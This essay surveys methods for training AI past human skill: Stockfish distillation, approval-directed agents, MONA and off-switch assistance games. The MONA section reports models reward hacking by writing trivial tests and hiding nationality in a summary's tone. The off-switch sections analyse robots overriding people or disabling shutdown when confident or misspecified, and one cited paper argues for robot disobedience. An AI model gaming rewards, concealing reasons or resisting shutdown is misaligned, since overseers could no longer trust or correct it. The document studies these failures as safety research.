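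A network trained to imitate a search may remain weaker than the search. After 40 days of training on the search's decisions, AlphaGo Zero's network alone had a rating of 3055, about 2,100 points below the full program but still above the professional Fan Hui's 2908. An imitator that looks no moves ahead can apparently outplay a professional if it learns from a player much stronger than that professional.

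### Copying a superhuman teacher

Chess offers a cleaner example because the copying happens only once. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, this would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers on the 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, a transformer predicts Stockfish's estimate for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without searching ahead.

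The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues class as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, while the version of Stockfish it learned from got 2713. The model's higher rating against people therefore doesn't mean that it surpassed Stockfish. People and programs on Lichess mostly play in separate pools, so the two ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, and programs punish the model's occasional tactical errors more severely.

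The model had some help from Stockfish in those games. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans without carrying one out. When its five best moves all appeared to have more than a 99% chance of winning, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and, if the check confirmed it, let Stockfish choose among them. The model's score on chess puzzles, 95.4%, may be a better measure of what it had learned. Stockfish solved 99.8%, and AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move solved 95.6%. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had already reported that a different training loss was enough to close the gap with AlphaZero on these puzzles.

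The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained also learned from Lichess games, about a hundred times as many as Ruoss and colleagues used, but none reached a rating much above 1500. Ruoss's smallest model had 9 million parameters, against 50 million for Zhang's, and its rating against programs was 2054. The studies differ in several ways. For example, Zhang's models saw only the moves and had to infer the board position from them. The most important difference is probably that Zhang's models learned to copy people's moves, while Ruoss's took only the positions from human games.

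Copying Stockfish's evaluations also worked better than copying its moves. In a test with small models, those trained to predict the value of every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while those trained to predict Stockfish's top move solved 65.7%. Much of the difference came from the amount of data, since each position has one top move but about 30 moves to evaluate.

Ruoss and colleagues say that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model much better than its teacher. They consider that a safety advantage, because the method has little potential to introduce unknown abilities suddenly. But it also means that the method needs a superhuman teacher to produce a superhuman model. Stockfish 16 gets its strength from search combined with a neural network that evaluates positions. That network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which used rules of thumb written by people.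 Human knowledge was therefore an early source of Stockfish's strength, but search improved on it before anyone trained a model to copy the result. The more recent *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also used such a teacher, Stockfish 17, to train a model that plays without search.

### What most decisions lack

The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded from AlphaGo Zero that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise" (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). But Go suits this kind of training unusually well. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

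AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of the game, so it could work out what the board would look like after any series of moves. A company considering a price cut has to guess how customers and competitors will react. Searching through more plans can make its decision worse, because the search may pick the plan whose predicted success depends most on a wrong guess.

The program also had a test of success that was certain and took little computation, though even in Go this required some care. Human players agree on when a game is over and which stones are dead, so the usual ways of counting can fail if a program stops too early. During training, the researchers used a stricter scoring rule that gives a definite result for any final position, and they returned to Chinese rules for the matches.

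Outside games, easily collected measures of success are often prone to reward hacking. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues mention that similar algorithms have worked well in robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. But a recommendation system can score well on clicks by showing people things they later wish they had ignored.

Finally, AlphaGo Zero could practise freely. It played 29 million games in its 40-day run, always against an opponent exactly as strong as itself, and a lost game used up only computing time. A city choosing a site for a hospital, by contrast, builds it once. The results take decades to appear and depend on many other events in the meantime, and nobody sees how the other site would have turned out. Residents may also disagree about what a good result would be. A system could still help by comparing many plans, but it would need somebody's judgement of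 those plans in place of a final score.

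## Agents that choose what a person would approve of

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed replacing a final score with a person's judgement. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the reference website Arbital, he describes an agent that estimates how a particular person, its overseer, would rate each available action after long consideration. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

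If $V(a)$ is the rating the overseer would give to action $a$, the agent chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)].$$

A goal-directed agent chooses the action whose expected results score highest. Suppose an AI bookkeeper discovers a loss that will upset the owner of a business. If its goal is for the owner to be satisfied at the end of the year, hiding the loss may be its best option. An approval-directed bookkeeper would estimate how the owner would rate hiding the loss from her. She would presumably rate it very low, even though she never thought to forbid it.

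This agent is still an optimiser, since it maximises the overseer's approval, and it has no demonstrations to imitate. But an action's consequences count only as far as the overseer considers them, so the foresight in the agent's plans has to come from her.

### Raising the overseer and the agent together

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. Christiano concludes that its decisions can be no better than those of the less capable of the two. In chess, the agent would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

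The agent could still be more useful than the overseer working alone. It predicts how she would rate its actions, so she doesn't have to rate most of them herself and can oversee many agents. It can also predict how she would rate an action if she had hours to spend on each decision, powerful computers and a staff of assistants.

She can also judge smaller decisions. A chess player who can't find the best move may still be able to tell which line of play is worth examining next. Christiano argues that if an agent makes billions of such choices each second, and she would approve of each one, the whole system can be much smarter than she is. AlphaGo's imitation network guided its search in a similar way, but AlphaGo could also learn from the results of finished games.

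Christiano's main plan for passing the limit is to strengthen the overseer and the agent together. A person starts by overseeing a simple agent. The agent then advises her, helps her to define a better overseer, or acts as the overseer of a more powerful successor. In a later essay on Arbital, he says that the overseer only has to stay within reach of the agent. It would be fine, for example, if she needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the agent made in seconds. (His more developed version of the plan, which gives the overseer the help of copies of a person, comes later.)

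The plan requires each overseer to recognise which changes are improvements. If she approves a successor that is more persuasive than she is but has worse judgement, that successor will help to choose the next one.

Giving the imagined overseer more time also has a drawback. Christiano worries that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. He is more comfortable asking what she would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions. Her answer would be easier to predict, but the shorter time adds less to her ability.

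### The bridge

The agent's behaviour also depends on how the overseer uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, an agent has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge is sound.

Suppose the agent could take a short detour instead of crossing the bridge, and the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, which is 99% likely, so its expected rating is 0.99. The detour is best only if the bridge would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.01. The agent therefore crosses, accepting a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes, because crossing a bridge that collapses gets the same rating of 0 as taking an unnecessary detour.

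Christiano suggests two remedies and recommends using both. First, the overseer can judge the action by what the agent knew, and rate crossing highly only if the agent knew that the bridge was safe. Second, she can give ratings that reflect how good or bad the possible results are. Suppose she gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour and 0 to a collapse. The expected rating of crossing is still 0.99, which is now lower than the detour's, so the agent takes the detour.

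These ratings make a collapse 1,000 times as bad as a detour, so the agent takes the detour whenever the risk is above 1 in 1,000. If the overseer had given the detour 0.98, a collapse would have been only 50 times as bad, and the agent would have crossed. The second remedy therefore requires her to put numbers on outcomes, much as the designer of a goal does, but she can do it for one decision at a time, when she can see the details.

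### Do mistakes stay small?

Christiano argues that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in goals. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, she gets a careless agent and soon notices the problem. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from her.

He also says that directing an agent by approval avoids locking in early design decisions. A goal-directed system might never correct a wrong goal or a flawed theory of how to make decisions, because correcting it would not serve the goal it already has. An approval-directed agent would change its own design whenever its overseer approved of the change. *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, applies the same reasoning to an agent that has been told to switch off but calculates that it could serve its user better by staying on. The agent switches off if she would rate that more highly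 than staying on.

In the Arbital essay on strengthening overseers, Christiano claimed that even a very rough model of people would be enough to prevent the worst results, since it takes little understanding to predict that people would not approve of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the agent might learn the wrong general rule. For example, it might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the utility slightly wrong, and do something fatal. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, and that the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that.

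Ryan Carey raised a different objection in the same discussion. He accepted that actions close to what people normally do would probably be acceptable even if they were slightly off. But an agent that searches for the highest rating isn't limited to normal actions. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is harmful but so persuasive that the overseer would rate it perfect. An agent that compares ten plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan, but one that compares a million will almost certainly find one and choose it over every honest plan with a lower rating.

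Christiano acknowledges a version of this problem. If real people rate the proposals during training, the agent may produce proposals that distort a person's judgement just by being seen. He notes that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. His argument about graceful failure therefore works well when the overseer is lazy, but less well when a powerful search can find her mistakes.

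The overseer also needs to be well informed. Suppose there is a diamond in one of two boxes. Christiano points out that the overseer can get a sensible choice from the agent without knowing where the diamond is, as long as she can judge which box is more likely to contain it, given everything the agent knows. That is far easier than judging a whole future, which someone writing a goal for a very powerful system might have to do. But if the agent has detected a crack in the bridge and the overseer has no way to learn of it, she will approve of crossing. Christiano calls it a big open question whether people could become well enough informed through, say, a week of working with AI assistants.

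### Approval inside the agent

Predicting what a person would approve of is hard, and a system might develop goals to do it. For example, it might choose its calculations by how much they improve its predictions, which would make it goal-directed internally.

Christiano responds by applying approval to the agent's internal decisions as well. The agent would run a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it. He argues that this would also help with misleading proposals. An agent that only maximises her rating may find an action that she rates highly because she doesn't understand it. An internally approval-directed agent wouldn't look for such an action, because she wouldn't approve of a search for her own mistakes.

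The agent can't choose every step this way, because working out what she would approve of itself takes computation. At the lowest level it has to follow fixed instructions or simple rules of thumb, which somebody chose because they generally lead to approved behaviour. Christiano points out that a goal-directed program also moves data around without calculating whether each move serves its goal.

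The overseer can also misjudge internal steps, which is a more serious difficulty. Small steps are easier to judge, but a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. Developers also usually build neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance, and nobody rates the individual calculations that result. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano concedes that the parts of such a system may simply end up optimised for the final rating. He doesn't find this very worrying because a bad action would still get a bad rating, but that isn't true when the overseer would rate the bad action highly.

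In 2014 Christiano doubted that developers could get approval-directed agents from what he called black-box search. In this approach, developers try out many agents and keep those that behave well in tests, without understanding how they work. There is little data on what people approve of, and developers would have no control over what went on inside the agents. An agent that earned high ratings in tests might behave differently afterwards, much as evolution selected people for reproduction without making them reliably pursue it.

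He later changed his mind and added a note to the essay, saying that powerful black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents. His main priority was now to make this work or find out exactly what prevents it. The change brought his proposal much closer to how developers train AI systems, but the note contains no solution to the problems he had listed.

### From grading steps to MONA

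Developers of language models came to a related idea through work on mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) proposed grading the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answers, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) studied the idea further. Grading steps gives a model more detailed feedback, and researchers have also proposed it as a defence against reward hacking. But under ordinary RL, a model gets the most reward by taking steps that both look good and lead to a high final score. If an innocent-looking first step makes it easier to cheat later, training still reinforces that step.

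*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tests a way to prevent this. The Google DeepMind project drew on Christiano's proposal. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had earlier disputed that superintelligent machines must pursue goals.

Ordinary RL credits each action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA credits action $a$ in situation $s$ only with

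$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but training rewards it only for steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. In a blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single steps are easier to evaluate than long sequences, and that cheating within one step is usually less dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence rewards after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer.

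### What the experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks. Within each comparison, both methods got the same rewards from the overseer.

In the first task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary RL was cheating. When asked to sort a list, for example, it wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It got lower scores on its own tests but did better on a separate set that the researchers had kept back.

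The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The model first summarised each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

Under ordinary RL, the model learned to score almost perfectly without triggering the penalty. It described English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, more negatively than identical Welsh ones, and then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

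In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still learned through ordinary RL to hide the information in the tone. They suspect its earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to conceal its reasons through RL, but the penalty probably didn't cause this.

The third task took place on a small grid, where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score by pushing in both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. With accurate approval, an agent trained to look only one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random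 errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but they could still find a number of steps at which it performed well without cheating.

### Where the approval comes from

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows a risk in Christiano's suggestion that an overseer could use the benefit of hindsight. They returned to the loan task and based the approval of each summary on its result, which was the decision that a separate, fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model in training soon learned again to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone and the approval depended on its decision.

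Giving the overseer better information can bring the problem back in a similar way. Suppose she asks a prediction market, where people bet on future events, how well each loan decision will turn out. The traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it was good. Any plan to strengthen the overseer with helpers faces this difficulty, because she needs their reasons as well as their forecasts.

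In practice, developers would probably have to train a model to give the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the camera task by replacing the exact approval with simple models that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the original team's data for a neural-network agent, cheating occurred in 91.5% of cases under ordinary RL and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

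The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results came from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval would keep an agent from cheating once it became competent.

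### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on imitation. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well an expert would do if she took over afterwards. An agent that always picks the highest-rated action will then do at least as well as the expert, on average, from every situation.

In the invented chess position from the first section, an imitator of club players wins 53% of its games. Suppose the overseer accurately rates the quiet move at 50%, the sacrifice at 60% and the third move, which no player considers, at 75%. The agent then plays the third move. If she wrongly rates the third move at 40%, the agent always plays the sacrifice and still wins more often than the imitator. The agent can outplay people because judging a move is often easier than thinking of it, but the proof assumes that the ratings are exact.

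People would give some superhuman moves low ratings. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only later that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be hard, and perhaps impossible, to get such a move from MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They think this limitation is worth accepting for strongly superhuman systems with unreliable rewards. For the systems of 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead.

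The MONA experiments don't measure how much useful performance the method gives up. In all three tasks, the extra reward that ordinary RL found came from cheating, so the MONA agents lost nothing of value by missing it. A fair test would need a task where some unexpected strategies exploit the reward and others are better than anything the overseer would have thought of.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and only a penalty on long programs kept this from increasing its reward. Developers can make the steps smaller so that each is easier to check, or let the agent explain an unfamiliar action before the overseer rates it, which might lead her to approve some good actions she would otherwise reject. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can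 make single-step cheating more likely, because the agent then gains from any explanation that persuades her, whether or not it is true.

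## Machines that stay uncertain about what people want

An agent that works for a person's approval can win it by persuading her. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that a machine should work for what she actually wants. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives three principles for this. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it doesn't initially know what they are, and its main evidence about them is what people do.

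A machine with a fixed objective has no reason to doubt it. If a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. Under Russell's proposal, the reward would depend on what the owner wants, and her attempts to stop the robot would be evidence that it had misunderstood her.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already expressed the idea as a game, with Russell as a co-author. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world. At each step $t$ both see the situation $s_t$, the human chooses an action $a^H_t$ and the robot chooses an action $a^R_t$. Both players try to maximise the same quantity,

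$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever determines how much the human values each result. She knows $\theta$ from the start, but the robot has only a prior, a probability for each possible value of $\theta$, which it updates as it watches her.

This is the reinforcement learning objective from the first section, with a second player and a hidden reward, so the machine is still an optimiser. Shah was unsure whether to call this kind of system goal-directed. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, it learns that she should have coffee, but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

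Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts by considering every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it concludes only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, which makes its average estimate 0.25, and it produces 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her. She does better by making one of each. This is worth 0.02 less to her than two staples, but a robot that interprets her choice as a lesson will then make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

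A perfect imitator would have made two staples. The robot in the assistance game produces far more because it works out what her two items were for and then uses its own abilities. The example also shows that people should sometimes teach instead of doing what is best at the moment. In a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, simulated demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than those of a simulated expert who only pursued the reward.

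Unless a person teaches it, a robot may be unable to tell two goals apart. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves one such limit. Suppose an action is the only best choice under goal A and one of two equally good choices under goal B. If the goals start out equally likely, seeing a perfectly rational person take this action raises the probability of A only to two thirds.

However, optimal teaching requires each player to understand the other's strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best joint solution treats both players as programmable, which people are not. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the human is rational and made larger games solvable. In their solutions, the simulated human still teaches, and the robot benefits from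 interpreting her actions as teaching.

### Learning the aim from bad attempts

The robot in the office example exceeds the woman partly because it can make more things. A harder test is whether a machine can infer what somebody was trying to do and then do it more skilfully. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, gave an early demonstration. Their method, T-REX, starts from a set of poor attempts that somebody has ranked from worst to best. A network learns to predict a reward for each moment, so that better attempts get higher totals. If $\hat J(\tau)$ is the predicted total for attempt $\tau$, training fits the probability that attempt $j$ is better than attempt $i$ as

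$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}.$$

For example, if two attempts have totals of 1 and 3, the second has an 88% chance of being better. An RL agent then trains to maximise the learned reward.

T-REX learned to play eight Atari games from 12 ranked attempts at each, and beat the best attempt in seven of them. In Breakout it scored 221, though the best attempt it learned from scored only 32. A method that directly imitated the same attempts did worse than their average in every game. In Space Invaders, the network gave the highest reward to a screen with all the aliens destroyed, which none of the attempts had reached.

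Most of these attempts came from partly trained RL agents, and the true game score determined their ranking. Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human beginners, again ranked by score:

| Game | Best human attempt | T-REX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

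Both failures were in maze games where the player must balance several objectives. Extrapolating from bad play is probably harder when the aim has many parts, as most human aims do. Rankings by people were also less reliable than the score. When online workers compared the RL agents' attempts, their majority choice was right 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best attempt in five of eight games.

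T-REX estimates the reward once and then optimises that estimate as if it were certain. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side won clearly, and nothing in the optimisation stage could correct this. In an assistance game, the machine stays uncertain about the reward while it acts, so the person can still correct it.

### The off switch

The most important correction is switching the machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this case. In the game, a robot has a plan worth $U$ to a human but is uncertain about $U$. It can carry out the plan without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

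Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs 10% of the time, she stops some good plans and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. The robot should still wait. The second row of the table shows what changes when it is nearly sure that the plan is good:

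| Probability of +10 | Act | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfect judge, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the robot believes about $U$, and is strictly better whenever the plan might be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by waiting, and it reliably learns from her decision whether the plan is worth carrying out. The result depends on the robot treating her use of the switch as a judgement of the plan. If it treated a shutdown as a random event unrelated to the plan's value, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

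With the fallible judge, the robot's best option depends on how confident it is that the plan is good. It should switch itself off if the probability of +10 is below about 0.18, wait for her decision if it is between 0.18 and 0.95, and bypass her if it is above 0.95. At 0.99, waiting would lose an average of 0.99 from good plans she wrongly stopped and save only 0.18 from bad plans she stopped, so the robot overrides her because it is trying to serve her.

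The researchers used a more realistic kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows a plan worth $U$, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how closely her decisions follow the plan's value. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain about the plan's value and she judges well, and less when it expects the plan to be very good or very bad and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five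 statistics.

### When deference runs out

Better information about what people want can make a machine less likely to wait for a person's decision, even though people generally want machines to be better informed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies people with several kinds of limited rationality and again finds that an AI system leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

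Designers could try to keep the robot artificially uncertain. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being good, but they program the robot to treat the chance as 90%. The robot then waits for the fallible judge and gets 8.9 on average instead of 9.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their simulations, and it grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but that making it underconfident leaves it not very useful.

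Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is that even a machine that remains uncertain has a reason to defer only if it can learn something by doing so. Suppose the robot has read everything the human ever wrote, can predict how she will decide, and still thinks the plan has a 30% chance of being bad. Acting then has a positive expected value, 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The robot would learn nothing new from her decision, so it acts, and if it expects her to press the switch, it has a reason to disable the switch first.

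The mathematics of assistance games supports him. In the office example, the robot can't learn any more once its turn begins, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that its best policy is then to maximise the reward for its average estimate of $\theta$. An ordinary optimiser with that average as its fixed goal would behave the same. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that its main result assumes the switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources available, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

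Russell and his co-authors answer part of this. If the robot knows what the human wants and she sometimes chooses badly, they say, it should prevent her mistakes. For example, it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car that takes her to preschool. They also point out that a machine that knows a person's preferences perfectly can still lack a fact that she knows, so it may need her to stop it from doing something disastrous.

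*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) makes a more general case for disobedience. When a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of her can always do better by following its estimate of what she wants than by obeying every order. A robot that always obeyed would therefore lose the chance to surpass human performance. Being able to disobey is an advantage over approval-directed agents, which can't follow a plan that their overseer would wrongly reject.

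These replies assume that the machine's confidence is justified. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the part of the machine that sets its confidence.

### Wrong models of people

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) made this objection with examples in which an error in the range of rewards the robot considers possible removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. To vary the earlier numbers, suppose the designers didn't consider that a plan could do harm, and the robot believes the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and +2 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6.8, while waiting for a person who wrongly stops it 10% of the time is worth 6.12. When she reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake, because its model includes no good reason to stop the plan.

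More observation doesn't correct this error, since evidence can't raise the probability of something the model leaves out. A similar problem arises if the machine is wrong about how behaviour reflects preferences. If it assumes that people do what they think best, it will conclude that somebody who keeps failing to quit smoking wants to smoke.

Carey argues that a machine should obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, it might be enough for one small, carefully checked component to work correctly, even if the machine's model of human preferences is wrong. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of doing this, and does not offer a design that meets the requirement.

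*Should Robots be Obedient?* suggests that a robot could sometimes notice that its model of a person's preferences is incomplete. A robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant considerations. With one common way of estimating preferences, a robot with a good model should nearly always obey a person's first order, so a robot inclined to refuse that order probably has a bad model and should switch to obedience. This check would catch some errors early, but it seems less likely to help when a model fits ordinary requests well and fails only in unusual situations.

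### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human has all the information relevant to the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a machine may avoid oversight even if the human is perfectly rational and the machine's model is correct.

In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files from a woman's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

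| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code gains more on version 1.0 than it loses on version 2.0, and she still decides correctly about modern code because she knows that is the only type the assistant asks about. The average rises to 1.75, which is the best the pair can do without further communication.

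Garber and colleagues proved that an AI system can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information or the system less can make the system defer less.

If the assistant told her what type of code it has, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. The researchers proved that full communication always allows the assistant to defer like this, but that limited communication can make it defer less than it would with no communication. A system that has examined millions of documents can't tell a person everything it found, so communication may not solve the problem in the cases where it is most needed.

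All this assumes that asking does no harm. In the earlier example with the perfect judge, waiting is worth only 0.2 more than acting once the robot is 99% sure, so the robot would stop asking if an interruption did her more than 0.2 worth of harm.

### Helping people build houses

Early experiments with assistance games used tiny worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only that person can see. Both players gain a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for every mistake.

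The researchers first tried PPO, a standard RL method that learns directly from rewards. With basic PPO, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. The best version they found, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, built 7% of the house when paired with a simulated human. They warn that this reward scheme could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting and doing the work itself.

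AssistanceZero extends the search that AlphaZero uses in games such as chess and Go. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning condition, but an assistant isn't told what the person will do next or what she wants. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict both, and the search uses these predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions. If the network gives a particular block an 80% chance of being right, placing it is worth an expected 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so the assistant should wait until the person has revealed more.

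In the same test, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. It reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158, and the pair completed more of the house than the human did alone. AssistanceZero did equally well without searching, so it had learned the skill and wasn't just using more computation than PPO.

Training the assistant required a realistic simulated human. Models that pursued the goal nearly optimally built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with other human models. Pure imitations of people predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because their small errors accumulated. A combination of imitation and search worked best. These results support the worry about wrong models, since the common assumption that people act almost optimally produced the least helpful assistants.

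Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two imitators. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other received further training on recordings of an experienced player acting as an assistant. The imitators reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 240 and 241, and each built less than 3% of the house. AssistanceZero reduced them to 179 and built 26%.

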